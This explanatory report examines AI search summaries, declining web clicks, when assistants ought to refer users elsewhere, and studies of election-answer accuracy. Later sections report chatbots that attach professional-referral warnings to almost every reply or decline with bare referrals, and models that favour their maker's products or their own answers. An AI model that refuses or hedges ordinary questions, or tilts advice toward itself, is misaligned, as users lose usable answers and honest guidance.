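UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. AI summaries don't account for all of these. In the experiment, half of all searches ended without a click to another site when the extension hid the Overviews, compared with 60% when it didn't.

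People in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding things at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that Overviews bring users no measurable benefit. But people were rating Google in general after two weeks, and over 95% in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. Such broad ratings could easily fail to reflect a few seconds saved per search, and they don't measure whether people got correct answers.

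A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot, for every search. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to escape it. Those who stayed rated Google only about 3 out of 5. This suggests that people don't want a chatbot for every search, though it doesn't show that AI Mode is bad at the questions people choose to ask it.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied how Google's AI Overviews affected traffic to a single website, Wikipedia. Google began testing Overviews in the United States in March 2024 but didn't bring them to India, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia until August. The researchers compared views of 52,262 English articles with views of the same articles in Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Indonesian, for 146 days before the test began and 146 days after. They used the other languages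 to estimate how views of the English articles would have changed without Overviews.

On this comparison, Overviews reduced traffic to each English article by about 220 views a day, or roughly 15%. That figure depends heavily on comparing views instead of percentages. The average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a drop of about 17%, while the paper's averages for the other languages imply a combined drop of about 13%. Because those editions are much smaller, their drop was only about 20 views per article, and subtracting that from the English drop of 242 still leaves about 220.

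Most of the effect disappears if the comparison uses percentages. One of the researchers' alternative models does this and gives a fall of 3.5%, while another gives 8.1%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan prefer 15% because a publisher's advertising income depends on the number of views. They also consider it a low estimate, since many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and hadn't yet seen Overviews. But whatever reduced reading in the other languages may well have reduced it in English by a similar proportion, so the smaller estimates deserve at least as much weight.

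### Less checking or less need to click

A fall in clicks can mean that people found all they needed in the summary or that they missed something important by stopping there, and the data record both as searches without a click. Someone who wants an actor's age and sees it in the summary has no reason to open Wikipedia, but someone who asks about ibuprofen and lisinopril and stops at the summary may never reach the warning about water tablets.

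Some of the evidence suggests that people with summaries had less need to read further. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated the largest fall for articles on culture (19.6%) and the smallest for science and technology (7.4%), which would make sense if a short summary is more often enough for a question about a celebrity than for one about science. In the browser experiment, people with summaries didn't search more often, though they might have if the summaries had left their questions unanswered.

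But people can be content with a wrong answer, as the car buyers misled by GPT-3.5 were. Overviews may also replace useful visits, not just trivial ones. If they mainly saved people from quick lookups, the remaining visits should be longer on average, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they opened.

People who click on a plain list of links are usually looking for an answer, not verifying one, so a lost click is not always a lost check. Opening a source that the summary cites is a much clearer sign of checking, and it is rare. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, which tracked 900 US adults in March 2025, found that people did so on about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. In the crawl by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages failed to support about one claim in nine, so some people must be missing errors that a click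 would have revealed.

### Which tool people choose for health questions

Surveys can record people's reasons for choosing a tool, which browsing records can't show. Most of the evidence is about health. By June 2026, 51% of US adults used AI chatbots at least occasionally (Pew Research Center, 2026), but far fewer rely on them for medical information. *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (The Star, 2026) reports a poll of 1,343 US adults by KFF, a health policy research organisation, in February and March 2026. About three in ten had turned to AI for health information in the past year, while about eight in ten had asked a doctor or other professional.

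Convenience seems to matter more than confidence in the answers. Healthcare Dive describes a Pew survey in which only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate on health, while nearly half found them very convenient.

People who use both search engines and chatbots ask them many of the same questions. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 281 people who had used both for health. Most (62%) went to a search engine first, and 14% to a chatbot. Similar shares asked search engines (85%) and chatbots (81%) about symptoms. The clear exception was administrative questions, which 40% put to search engines and only 21% to chatbots. This fits the Australian experiment by Simmich and colleagues, in which Google users seemed to do better at finding an address or phone number.

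How serious the question is also affects the choice. In 2024, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, watched 27 people think aloud as they researched whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression and a question of their own, such as whether to take statins. The more serious the problem, the more likely people were to say they would compare several sources. Many used ChatGPT as a starting point, even when they distrusted it, because it gave them a summary and better search terms for Google.

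### What people say about checking, and what they do

None of the people Wardle and colleagues interviewed reported stopping at Google's AI Overview. Five said they skipped it, and others read it and carried on to the ordinary results. In the browsing records from March 2025, however, people clicked an ordinary result on only 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

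The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because the interviews were about health, while the browsing records covered everything people looked up, including many questions not worth checking. People can also compare a summary with the text under the links without clicking. But the people interviewed had a researcher beside them asking whether they trusted what they saw, which would make almost anyone more careful. Most were also graduates, and the researchers had recruited them through loose personal connections. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people think they should check than of how often they do.

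Many people say they don't check health information they get from AI. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 297 people in several countries, in which only 19.4% of those who had got health information from a chatbot cross-checked it. That figure comes from just 12 people, so it is very rough. People checked information from search engines more often. In KFF's much larger 2026 poll, about 42% of those who used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

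Failing to check is less worrying if people don't act on the answer. Yun and Bickmore found that 48.4% of chatbot users followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines. Some may have asked out of curiosity, or about something too minor to be worth checking.

When people do check, their checks may not catch errors. About half of the interviewees trusted an AI answer more when it matched something they had already seen or heard. One explained, "it's echoing what I saw already." Such a match is useful evidence only if the two sources are independent.

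In the browser experiment, Google's AI Overviews were most likely to replace a visit to a website among older users and those comfortable with AI tools. Hiding the Overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search among people over 37 and 0.18 among younger people. It added about 0.28 clicks among people who were comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among those who were less so. Yun and Bickmore found that younger people were more likely to use chatbots for health, but this experiment does not suggest that they check Google's summaries less than older people do.

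## The case for and against sending users to a better tool

People rarely open a source to check an assistant's answer, so many will learn that another tool would have served them better only if the assistant tells them. Whether it should is partly an ethical question, and the answer depends heavily on whether it still responds to what they asked.

### Four alternatives to a plain answer

An assistant that has reason to doubt its own answer can do four things besides answering as usual. For the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, they might look like this:

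| Act | What the user gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with a pointer | The usual advice, plus a suggestion to ask a pharmacist | The user reads the advice and ignores the suggestion |
| Searching on the user's behalf | An answer that the assistant has written from a drug-information page | The user doesn't see what other pages contain |
| Answering in part | An account of the general risk, with no verdict on this person's case | The user takes the part for the whole |
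| Declining with a referral | Only the suggestion to ask a pharmacist | The user can't reach a pharmacist and has nothing |

The ways of sending a user to a better tool differ morally because they leave the user with different choices. Someone who gets an answer and a pointer to another tool can use either or both. An assistant that declines to answer has decided on the user's behalf that an imperfect answer is worse than none, so declining needs the most justification.

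A partial answer is honest only if the user can see that it is partial. A paragraph about ibuprofen and the kidneys looks complete, but if it ends with "this also depends on what else you take", a user who also takes water tablets knows to ask about them.

An assistant that searches does the work itself instead of sending the user elsewhere, and its developer is still responsible for what it reads and leaves out. Libraries make a similar distinction. St. Louis Public Library's *Reference Policy* separates referral, in which staff direct someone to a database or an outside agency, from research, in which they help someone cover a topic in depth.

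### Honesty and the duty to refer

When an assistant answers confidently, people may reasonably assume that the answer is about as good as they could get. If its developer knows from tests that another source is far more reliable for that kind of question, an answer that leaves this out misleads people even if it contains no false statement.

Even if everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, knowing this in general doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They depended on the chatbot to indicate when they should be careful, but it didn't do so.

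Clients depend on doctors, lawyers and librarians in a similar way, and all three professions have rules about it. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them in *Good medical practice* to refer a patient to another suitably qualified practitioner "when this serves their needs". The GMC's *Annex* of extracts from its standards adds that doctors must recognise and work within the limits of their competence. The American Medical Association (AMA) tells doctors in its code of ethics to base a referral on the patient's medical needs, explain the reasons for it, and urge patients to find out about any extra costs under their health plan.

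The "duty to refer" is looser than its name suggests. According to the AMA, a doctor's obligation to promote patients' interests "can include" referring them. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.1* (2023), its model rule for lawyers, requires competence and doesn't mention referral. Under the comments that North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2016) attaches to the same rule, a lawyer facing an unfamiliar problem can refer the client, study the subject, or work with someone who already knows it. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.1 Competence* has a matching comment on whether a referral is feasible. Lawyers therefore owe their clients competent help, which they can often provide without sending them elsewhere.

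Librarians have the most practical advice. The University of Illinois Library's *Reference Referral Policy* (2021) tells staff that a referral is not a failure, and asks them to consider one if a question would take them longer than 10 to 15 minutes. They should also check whether a specialist will be available in time. If no specialist is free during an online chat, they give the person any relevant information they have found and the specialist's contact details.

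These codes only partly apply to chatbots. A doctor can lose their licence and owes loyalty to a particular patient. Neither is true of a chatbot, whose developer has millions of customers. But the duty exists because clients often can't tell when an adviser lacks the knowledge to help, and this reason still applies to chatbots. It may apply more strongly, because a chatbot writes just as fluently about subjects it handles badly.

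However, copying librarians' rules exactly would go too far. The *Health and Medical Reference Guidelines* (2015) of the Reference and User Services Association, an American librarians' body, forbid staff to interpret diagnoses or recommend treatments. A chatbot under the same rule couldn't explain a blood test result, which is one of the more useful things it can do.

### Seeing several sources

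The arguments so far assume that the other tool is more accurate. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) argues that a list of sources has value even when a single answer would be correct. It responds to *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which proposed replacing a search engine's index and ranking with one language model that would answer questions as an expert does.

Shah and Bender imagine a tenant who searches for "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A tenant who looks through them learns what kinds of help exist and can start to tell them apart. A single paragraph combining several of those pages hides the range, so the tenant may not realise there was a choice.

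In another of their examples, someone in the United States wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse but doesn't know that which number they can call depends on their hospital or insurance plan. A page of links shows the names of different hospitals and insurers, which might give them a clue, while a chatbot might simply give a number.

Some of the paper's claims are out of date. Shah and Bender thought it would take "science-fiction level advances" for a chatbot to replace a human specialist in the nurse example, because language models would not know that the number depended on the caller's plan. A current assistant can ask which insurer the person has, search for the number and link to the page. They also worried that chatbots would accept false assumptions in questions, but in NPR's propaganda test the chatbots were better at avoiding this than the search engines.

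The point about range has held up better, since Wright and colleagues still found more variety in Google's results than in models' answers. But search results also include the predatory companies, and a frightened tenant may click on one. An assistant could instead describe the kinds of help available, name several organisations and warn about the companies, which would keep much of the benefit of variety without sending the tenant elsewhere.

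Their later paper, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), adds that some friction is useful because it helps people question what they find and refine what they are asking. The experiments on learning somewhat support this, though their results conflict. The paper also cites a survey of more than 1,300 people, 61% of whom couldn't imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality. Many users would therefore see useful friction as a nuisance.

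Shah and Bender accept that a chatbot can work well for simple lookups, except on sensitive topics such as mixing alcohol with a strong painkiller. The 2024 paper also suggests using one to find a half-remembered film title, because an ordinary search will quickly confirm the answer. For everything else, Shah and Bender propose either a single system that supports many kinds of searching, which wouldn't need to redirect users, or a set of tools with "clear hand-offs" between them, which would.

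### When redirection does harm

Critics call redirection paternalistic, since an adult who asks a question has usually decided that they want an answer. This is a good objection to declining to answer but a weak one to suggesting another source, which the user can ignore. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can weaken people's control over their own decisions, has categories that help separate the two. It classes "I'd recommend checking with a doctor" as admitting uncertainty, "This is ultimately your decision to make" as preserving the user's authority, and "I don't think I should be your primary source for this" as setting a boundary. An assistant can be open about its limits without setting such a boundary. RUSA's draft *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022) includes a useful warning to librarians to focus on what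 the person wants to know and not redirect them to something the librarian prefers.

A company might also redirect users to protect itself. Under the GMC's *Delegation and referral*, doctors who refer a patient properly are accountable for the decision to refer but not for what the next professional does. If the same were true of AI companies, they could reduce their accountability by referring everyone. But they also have commercial reasons to keep users from leaving.

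Advice can be good even if the company has a selfish motive for giving it. Telling someone to see a doctor about chest pain is right whoever benefits. The important question is whether the company would give the same advice if nobody could blame it for the answer. Users can't know this, but they can judge whether the advice fits their case. A referral that includes a specific reason, such as "because you also take a water tablet", is more likely to be for their benefit than one that would fit any health question.

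Referrals do the most harm to people who can't follow them. *CARE* (2026) looked at AI tools for reproductive health, some of which told users to see a clinician before giving them any information they could act on. One participant imagined getting this reply to an urgent question during sex and said, "I'm just going to ignore it and go to a different site." Another trusted a chatbot because it mostly told people to talk to a physician. That trust is understandable, but a referral doesn't help someone who needs an answer tonight or can't afford an appointment.

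*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) found a similar split in mental health. Some people with access to care later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell them to seek help. The mental health professionals in the study generally supported referrals because they considered a model's replies too unpredictable in a crisis. But one warned that giving someone only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them".

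Under the lawyers' rules, a lawyer may help outside their usual field in an emergency when referring the client to someone else is impractical, but should do only what is reasonably necessary. An assistant could do the same by giving the safest useful information it has, stating what it can't judge and explaining where to get help. If the user is in danger, it should still give the referral first.

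Sometimes the recommended tool is worse. "Google it" would have been poor advice for someone asking about the false stories in NPR's test, though better advice for people in the British symptoms trial. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* describes an alarming case from October 2021, when Google displayed a list of things not to do after someone has a seizure but left out the words "Do not", so the list read as instructions. The source page has since changed.

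Which tool is better also depends on who is using it. The same paper describes a 2016 experiment by Bickmore and others in which 89 adults looked for a suitable clinical trial. Among people who found health information hard to understand, 33% succeeded with help from a conversational program and none did with only an ordinary search engine. Sending them to the search engine would have made things worse. The GMC requires doctors who refer a patient to an unregulated service to be confident that someone checks its safety and quality. A comparable rule would have assistants recommend a particular page, database or service with a good record on the kind of question being asked, rather than the web in general.

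If a better source is online, the assistant can often read it for the user, which is probably the best argument against redirecting users for simple facts. For example, the assistant can get today's visa fee from the embassy's page in seconds and link to the page so the user can confirm it.

But an assistant's search doesn't always replace the user's own. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models used less local and less varied news than search engines, and users are less likely to notice which sources a written answer relies on. The assistant also can't use some sources, such as a subscription database or a physical examination, and the model may not search at all.

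### A rule for when to redirect

Most of these arguments come down to how much the other tool would help and what it would cost the user to switch. Suppose that *e*₁ is the chance that the user ends up with an undetected error after reading the assistant's answer, and *e*₂ is the chance if they use the other tool. If an error costs *C* and switching costs *S*, the assistant should redirect when

(*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *C* > *S*

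In a hypothetical case, switching to another tool takes 5 minutes and reduces undetected errors from 8% to 3%. If the question is about a visa application and a mistake would take 1,000 minutes to sort out, switching saves an average of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 minutes. The assistant should redirect the user, since that is ten times as long as switching takes. If the question is about a shop's opening hours and a mistake would waste 20 minutes, switching saves an average of only 1 minute, so the assistant should just answer. Switching breaks even when a mistake would waste 100 minutes.

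Minutes are a crude measure of harm such as a damaged kidney, but any unit will do if both sides of the comparison use it. *S* should include more than time. For someone who would have to pay for a doctor's appointment or travel to a library, *S* may be so large that only a serious risk justifies advising them to use the other source. If they can't reach that source at all, recommending it doesn't help them.

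Under the same rule, the case for sending the user elsewhere is weaker when the assistant can search for itself. If a search of a few seconds would cut the error rate from 8% to 4%, the assistant should search for all but the most trivial questions. Sending the user elsewhere would then lower the error rate by only one more percentage point, so the 5-minute switch would be worthwhile only if an error would set the user back more than 500 minutes.

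### People who ignore the advice

Many users will read the assistant's answer and go no further. This reduces the benefit of a pointer but doesn't usually make it a mistake, because people who ignore it don't spend time switching. In the visa example, each person who follows the pointer gains an average of 45 minutes (50 minus 5). If only one person in a hundred follows it, the average gain across all users is 27 seconds, which is still more than the five seconds or so it takes to read. If an error would waste 120 minutes, however, those who switch gain only 1 minute on average. With one follower in a hundred, the average gain is then about half a second, which is less than the time it takes to read the pointer.

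Ignoring a referral does more harm when the assistant has declined to answer. Suppose that 40% of people go to the recommended tool, which leaves them with an undetected error 3% of the time, and the other 60% ask a forum, which does so 20% of the time. The overall rate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 20% = 13.2%, compared with 8% if the assistant had just answered. If the assistant answers and adds a pointer that 40% follow, the rate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 8% = 6%.

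An assistant that declines to answer might persuade more people to switch tools, because they have no answer to settle for. If 80% switched after a refusal but only 10% after an answer with a pointer to the better tool, declining would give a slightly lower error rate, 6.4% compared with 7.5%. But on these numbers, declining beats a plain answer only if more than about 71% of people follow the referral, which seems unlikely for people who can't easily reach the recommended source.

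### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

The assistant also has to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and its average error rate can be a misleading guide. Suppose its 8% error rate combines a 2% rate on the easy 80% of questions with a 32% rate on the hard 20%, while the other tool is wrong on 3% of both kinds. Sending every user to the other tool would increase errors on the easy questions but greatly reduce them on the hard ones.

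If each error wastes 1,000 minutes, redirecting every question saves an average of 45 minutes per question after subtracting the time spent switching. Redirecting only the hard questions raises the average saving to 57 minutes. Redirecting hard questions saves time even if an error wastes just 20 minutes, because lowering the error rate by 29 percentage points saves an average of 5.8 minutes per hard question, and switching takes 5.

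It isn't clear how well current assistants could tell the two kinds apart. The models that Amani and colleagues tested tended to search where their memory was weaker, but several leading models still guess on about half of the obscure questions they can't answer correctly.

Redirecting by subject avoids this problem but causes another. An assistant that sends every medical question to a doctor treats "what is a normal body temperature?" the same as a question about mixing drugs. The American Academy of Family Physicians policy *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care* objects to a similar practice in hospitals, calling mandatory referrals discriminatory if they depend on a doctor's specialty and ignore what the individual doctor can do. The objection is about fairness to doctors, but patients also lose if they wait for a specialist when their current doctor could have helped.

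### Warnings that appear on almost every answer

Redirecting by subject also produces so many warnings that people may stop reading them. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models written cases about mental health treatment and had a language model classify the 35,055 replies. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of replies recommended consulting a professional, and 66% did even when the same case came from a clinician. Overall, 85% of replies recommended a professional, but only 11% stated that the model wasn't qualified to give medical recommendations.

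Advice that appears in 95% of replies gives people almost no information about their own case. Suppose one question in ten needs a professional, and the assistant recommends one in 95% of its replies, including every reply to those questions. A user who sees the recommendation then has about a 10.5% chance of needing a professional, up from 10% before reading the reply. If the assistant recommended a professional in only 20% of replies, still including all the cases that need one, the chance would rise to 50%.

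The 95% figure doesn't prove that the models warn too often, because all the cases were about mental health treatment, where involving a professional is often sensible. The study also didn't test whether people ignored the advice. Everyday questions about sleep or stress might prompt fewer warnings.

Models adjust their advice to some extent. *Please Reach Out* (2026) found that models referred people more often when the mental health problems described were more severe. But the models differed on whether to include a helpline, even when a message suggested that the person was suicidal. The paper leaves open how a model should choose where to send people. For someone in crisis, that choice may matter more than whether the reply contains a referral, because a number they can call now is more useful than advice to find a therapist.

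## Whether assistants recommend against themselves in practice

When an assistant sends someone to a better tool, its developer may lose a customer, so the developer has a reason to prefer an assistant that answers everything itself. Advertising and commissions on purchases can strengthen that reason. The main companies have published commitments not to act on it, but those commitments don't show how their assistants behave. Some of the most detailed evidence on behaviour comes from questions about voting, for which the official election website is an obviously better source.

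### Adverts and other reasons to keep users

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and Go, a cheap paid plan, but not the more expensive plans. The company promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers.

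That promise covers an advertiser paying for a favourable answer. It doesn't remove the incentive to keep people in the chat, because someone who leaves for a library catalogue sees no more adverts.

Anthropic made the opposite choice in *Claude is a space to think*, also from February 2026, which commits the company to keeping adverts and sponsored links out of conversations with Claude. Anthropic still loses money if a subscriber cancels. But because subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, it earns nothing extra from longer conversations, which use more computing power, so it has less reason to object if Claude sends a subscriber elsewhere for one question. Google's incentives are more mixed because it also sells adverts beside its search results, so it can earn money from people who skip the AI summary.

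Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise fairly cheaply. Free-plan users can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages a day. A researcher could open a few hundred Free accounts, turn adverts off in a random half, and use every account to ask the same questions about what to buy and where to look things up. If the assistant recommended advertisers' products more often, or outside sources less often, in the accounts with adverts, the adverts would be the likely cause.

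### What the companies' own rules require

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should admit uncertainty and not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice, although it may consider harm its own conduct could do to the company.

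Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This rule clearly applies when Claude declines a request. It applies less clearly when Claude can give a passable answer but another tool would give a better one. That situation is more common, and it is the one in which the company has something to lose.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points to a section called "No other objectives", which commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, also required the assistant to express uncertainty and to support people's ties with others instead of encouraging them to depend on it. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes another principle,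 that ChatGPT should not conceal relevant facts to nudge a user in a particular direction. The existence of a much more reliable source is presumably a relevant fact, so an assistant that knew of one and did not mention it would break at least the spirit of the rule.

Both companies accept that their models don't always behave as intended. Anthropic warns in its preamble that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI has built a set of 596 short conversations, each with its own marking guide, to test whether models comply with the Model Spec. The set covers 225 points, with an average of fewer than three conversations per point. That is enough to find a rule that a model ignores completely, but not to measure a slight bias towards the company's own products.

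### Tests of whether models favour their makers

*DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people against their own interests. In its brand bias category, each prompt asks the chatbot to give a balanced comparison of several language models, name the single most advanced model, or rate itself against its competitors.

These answers are hard to score fairly because the best model sometimes comes from the assistant's own maker. When Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026, Claude could have recommended itself without bias. A model that doesn't search may also recommend an outdated model, from its own maker or another, simply because its training data doesn't cover newer ones.

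Comparing models with each other gets round most of this. Give several companies' models the same questions and calculate

self-favouring = (how often a model names its own maker's product) − (how often other makers' models name it)

Suppose ChatGPT recommends ChatGPT in 60% of its answers, and Claude and Gemini recommend ChatGPT in 45% of theirs. The 45% reflects ChatGPT's fame and perceived merits. The 15-point difference is a reasonable estimate of self-favouring, though some of it could come from ChatGPT having more up-to-date information about OpenAI's products.

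Brand recognition strongly affects which products models recommend. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three models on lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. In each list, one brand was real, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. A model choosing at random would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time, but the models picked it in all 670 trials.

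Because the products were otherwise tied, a model that uses the brand name only to break ties would choose the famous brand every time, which makes the bias look overwhelming. The trials therefore show that the preference is consistent, but not how much better an unknown product would have to be to win. Preferring a recognised name is also fairly sensible when the alternatives are nine brands that nobody has ever mentioned. The result is still worrying for specialist tools, because if the same habit extends to sources of information, a model may suggest Google or Wikipedia when a little-known public database would be better, even without any commercial motive.

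Models can favour their own writing as well as their maker's brand. When Feng and colleagues had language models compare medical answers, GPT-5.5 noticeably favoured its own. An assistant that rates its own answers too highly will also be less likely to refer users to other tools, even if its developer isn't trying to keep them.

### A test of whether assistants name a better tool

To test for brand bias, researchers ask the model directly about AI products. People with ordinary questions don't do that, so it matters more whether the assistant mentions a better source without being asked. A good experiment would start with questions for which earlier trials had shown which tool was most accurate, and these might include a quotation to trace, a drug interaction, a list of candidates and the current fee for a visa. It would also need plenty of questions that the assistant answers best itself,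 because otherwise a model that ended every reply with "try a search engine" would get a perfect score.

Researchers would ask each model every question twice, once as an ordinary user would put it and once with "Where would I get the most reliable answer?" added. If a model named the right source only when asked for one, that would suggest it can identify the source but doesn't usually recommend it unprompted.

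The researchers should also vary whether the better tool belongs to the assistant's own maker, a rival company, or a noncompeting public body. If an assistant often recommended public databases but rarely recommended equally helpful rival products, commercial bias would be a plausible explanation. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55%, the study would need about 520 answers of each kind. This would be inexpensive because the study needs no human participants unless it also tests whether people follow the recommendations.

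### Sending voters to official sources

Companies have had policies of redirecting voters since before the 2024 US election. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports two early approaches. In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit which election questions its chatbot Bard and its AI search would answer. In February 2024, Anthropic announced a trial of a pop-up that would send people who asked election questions to TurboVote, a website run by the nonpartisan nonprofit Democracy Works. Anthropic explained that it didn't train its model often enough to provide real-time information.

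For the November 2026 midterms, the three companies planned the following:

| Company | What the voter gets | Source of the voting information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's usual answer, with a banner linking to TurboVote | Democracy Works |
| OpenAI | Voting information inside ChatGPT, with links to official sources | Democracy Works, which works with election officials |
| Google | Official resources and interactive tools in Search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini | State and local governments, and Democracy Works |

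The Google row comes from Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the banner appears on Claude.ai when someone asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, the sample banner also warns that Claude's information may be out of date.

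Of the three, Anthropic comes closest to having an assistant recommend against itself, because it sends people to another website and acknowledges why they might need it. OpenAI mostly brings the better source into the answer, so the user doesn't have to leave. Neither company loses much business this way. Democracy Works doesn't sell a chatbot, and a voter who checks a deadline on TurboVote will probably come back. Election banners are therefore weak evidence that an assistant would recommend a competitor.

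Questions about voting make up a small share of use, though they can still come from many people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyses 250,000 conversations from one week, found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%.

### How often assistants mention the official site

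States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) measured how often assistants direct voters to their state's election website. In January and February 2026, researchers collected 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews to common questions about voting in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 39.4% of its answers, and AI Overviews did so in 55.6%.

These averages conceal a large difference between questions about the nearest polling place and everything else:

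| | Polling place: mentioned the site | Polling place: linked to it | Other questions: mentioned the site | Other questions: linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.2% | 82.4% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Google's written summaries | 100% | 66.7% | 50% | 26.4% |

According to States United, the assistants couldn't name a polling place without the voter's address, so they had to send people to the official lookup tool. The polling-place columns are probably based on few answers (88.2% would fit 15 out of 17), but the gap for ChatGPT is too wide to be chance. On this evidence, assistants redirect people when they have no answer, and much less often when they have one that another source could improve.

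The assistants' answers about candidates were the least complete and the least likely to give voters the official link. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and it relied heavily on Wikipedia. The state's filing records would have shown who was running, but answers about candidates almost never linked to a state election site.

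From about 2 February, partway through the study, Google returned only a list of links, with no written summary, for many election searches. States United reports that the share of these answers mentioning an official site fell to 0%, but this overstates the change because the researchers counted only mentions in explanatory text. The lists still contained an average of 1.6 to 1.9 links to state government sites. A voter could reach official information from them, but got no advice on which of nine or ten links to trust.

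The study's explanation for the change is also doubtful. The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its reply mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to earn money from. States United treats this as the company's stated reason, but a language model has no special access to its developer's decisions and may have produced a merely plausible answer. The reply therefore isn't evidence of a commercial motive, though Google may well have had one.

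### The autumn test of seven products

States United measured error rates of 6.9% for Google and 8.2% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025, then found no factual errors in early 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a larger test closer to the election, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode.

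In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% of answers could mislead someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Gardner's summary doesn't give the size of the October sample, so the difference between Claude and Copilot may be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the larger gap between Claude and ChatGPT.

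The two studies could both be right about ChatGPT. States United asked a short list of standard questions in three states. Dewey Digital took its wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races across the country. People may type fuller questions into a chatbot than into a search box, so the autocomplete wording could have been harder to answer than the questions ChatGPT normally gets.

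NPR reported the companies' replies in November. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic is probably right about the TurboVote banner, because the company describes it only as a feature of Claude.ai, and anyone using the developer interface would have seen the answer without it. But the test counted wrong answers, and the banner couldn't have reduced their number, because it appears beside the answer and doesn't change what Claude writes. It could still have helped a voter discover the error.

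Web search might have reduced that number. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of its test questions about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic concluded that people asking about the midterms were consistently getting up-to-date information. But its test measured only whether Claude searched, not whether it found the right page or reported it correctly. If the nonprofit's web results are sound, frequent searching was not enough to ensure correct answers.

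According to Gardner, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no response, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers did cite an official source, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish, so most were of little use to voters who read only Spanish.

### Whether voters follow the pointer

The April post from Anthropic and the midterm posts from OpenAI and Google give no figures for how many people open the banner or the official links. The nearest comparison is with ordinary citations, and people open a source cited in an AI Overview on only about 1% of visits. A banner is easier to notice than a citation, and someone worried about a registration deadline has more reason to check than someone looking up an actor's age. Still, a very high share of people would have to open the links to make up for the errors.

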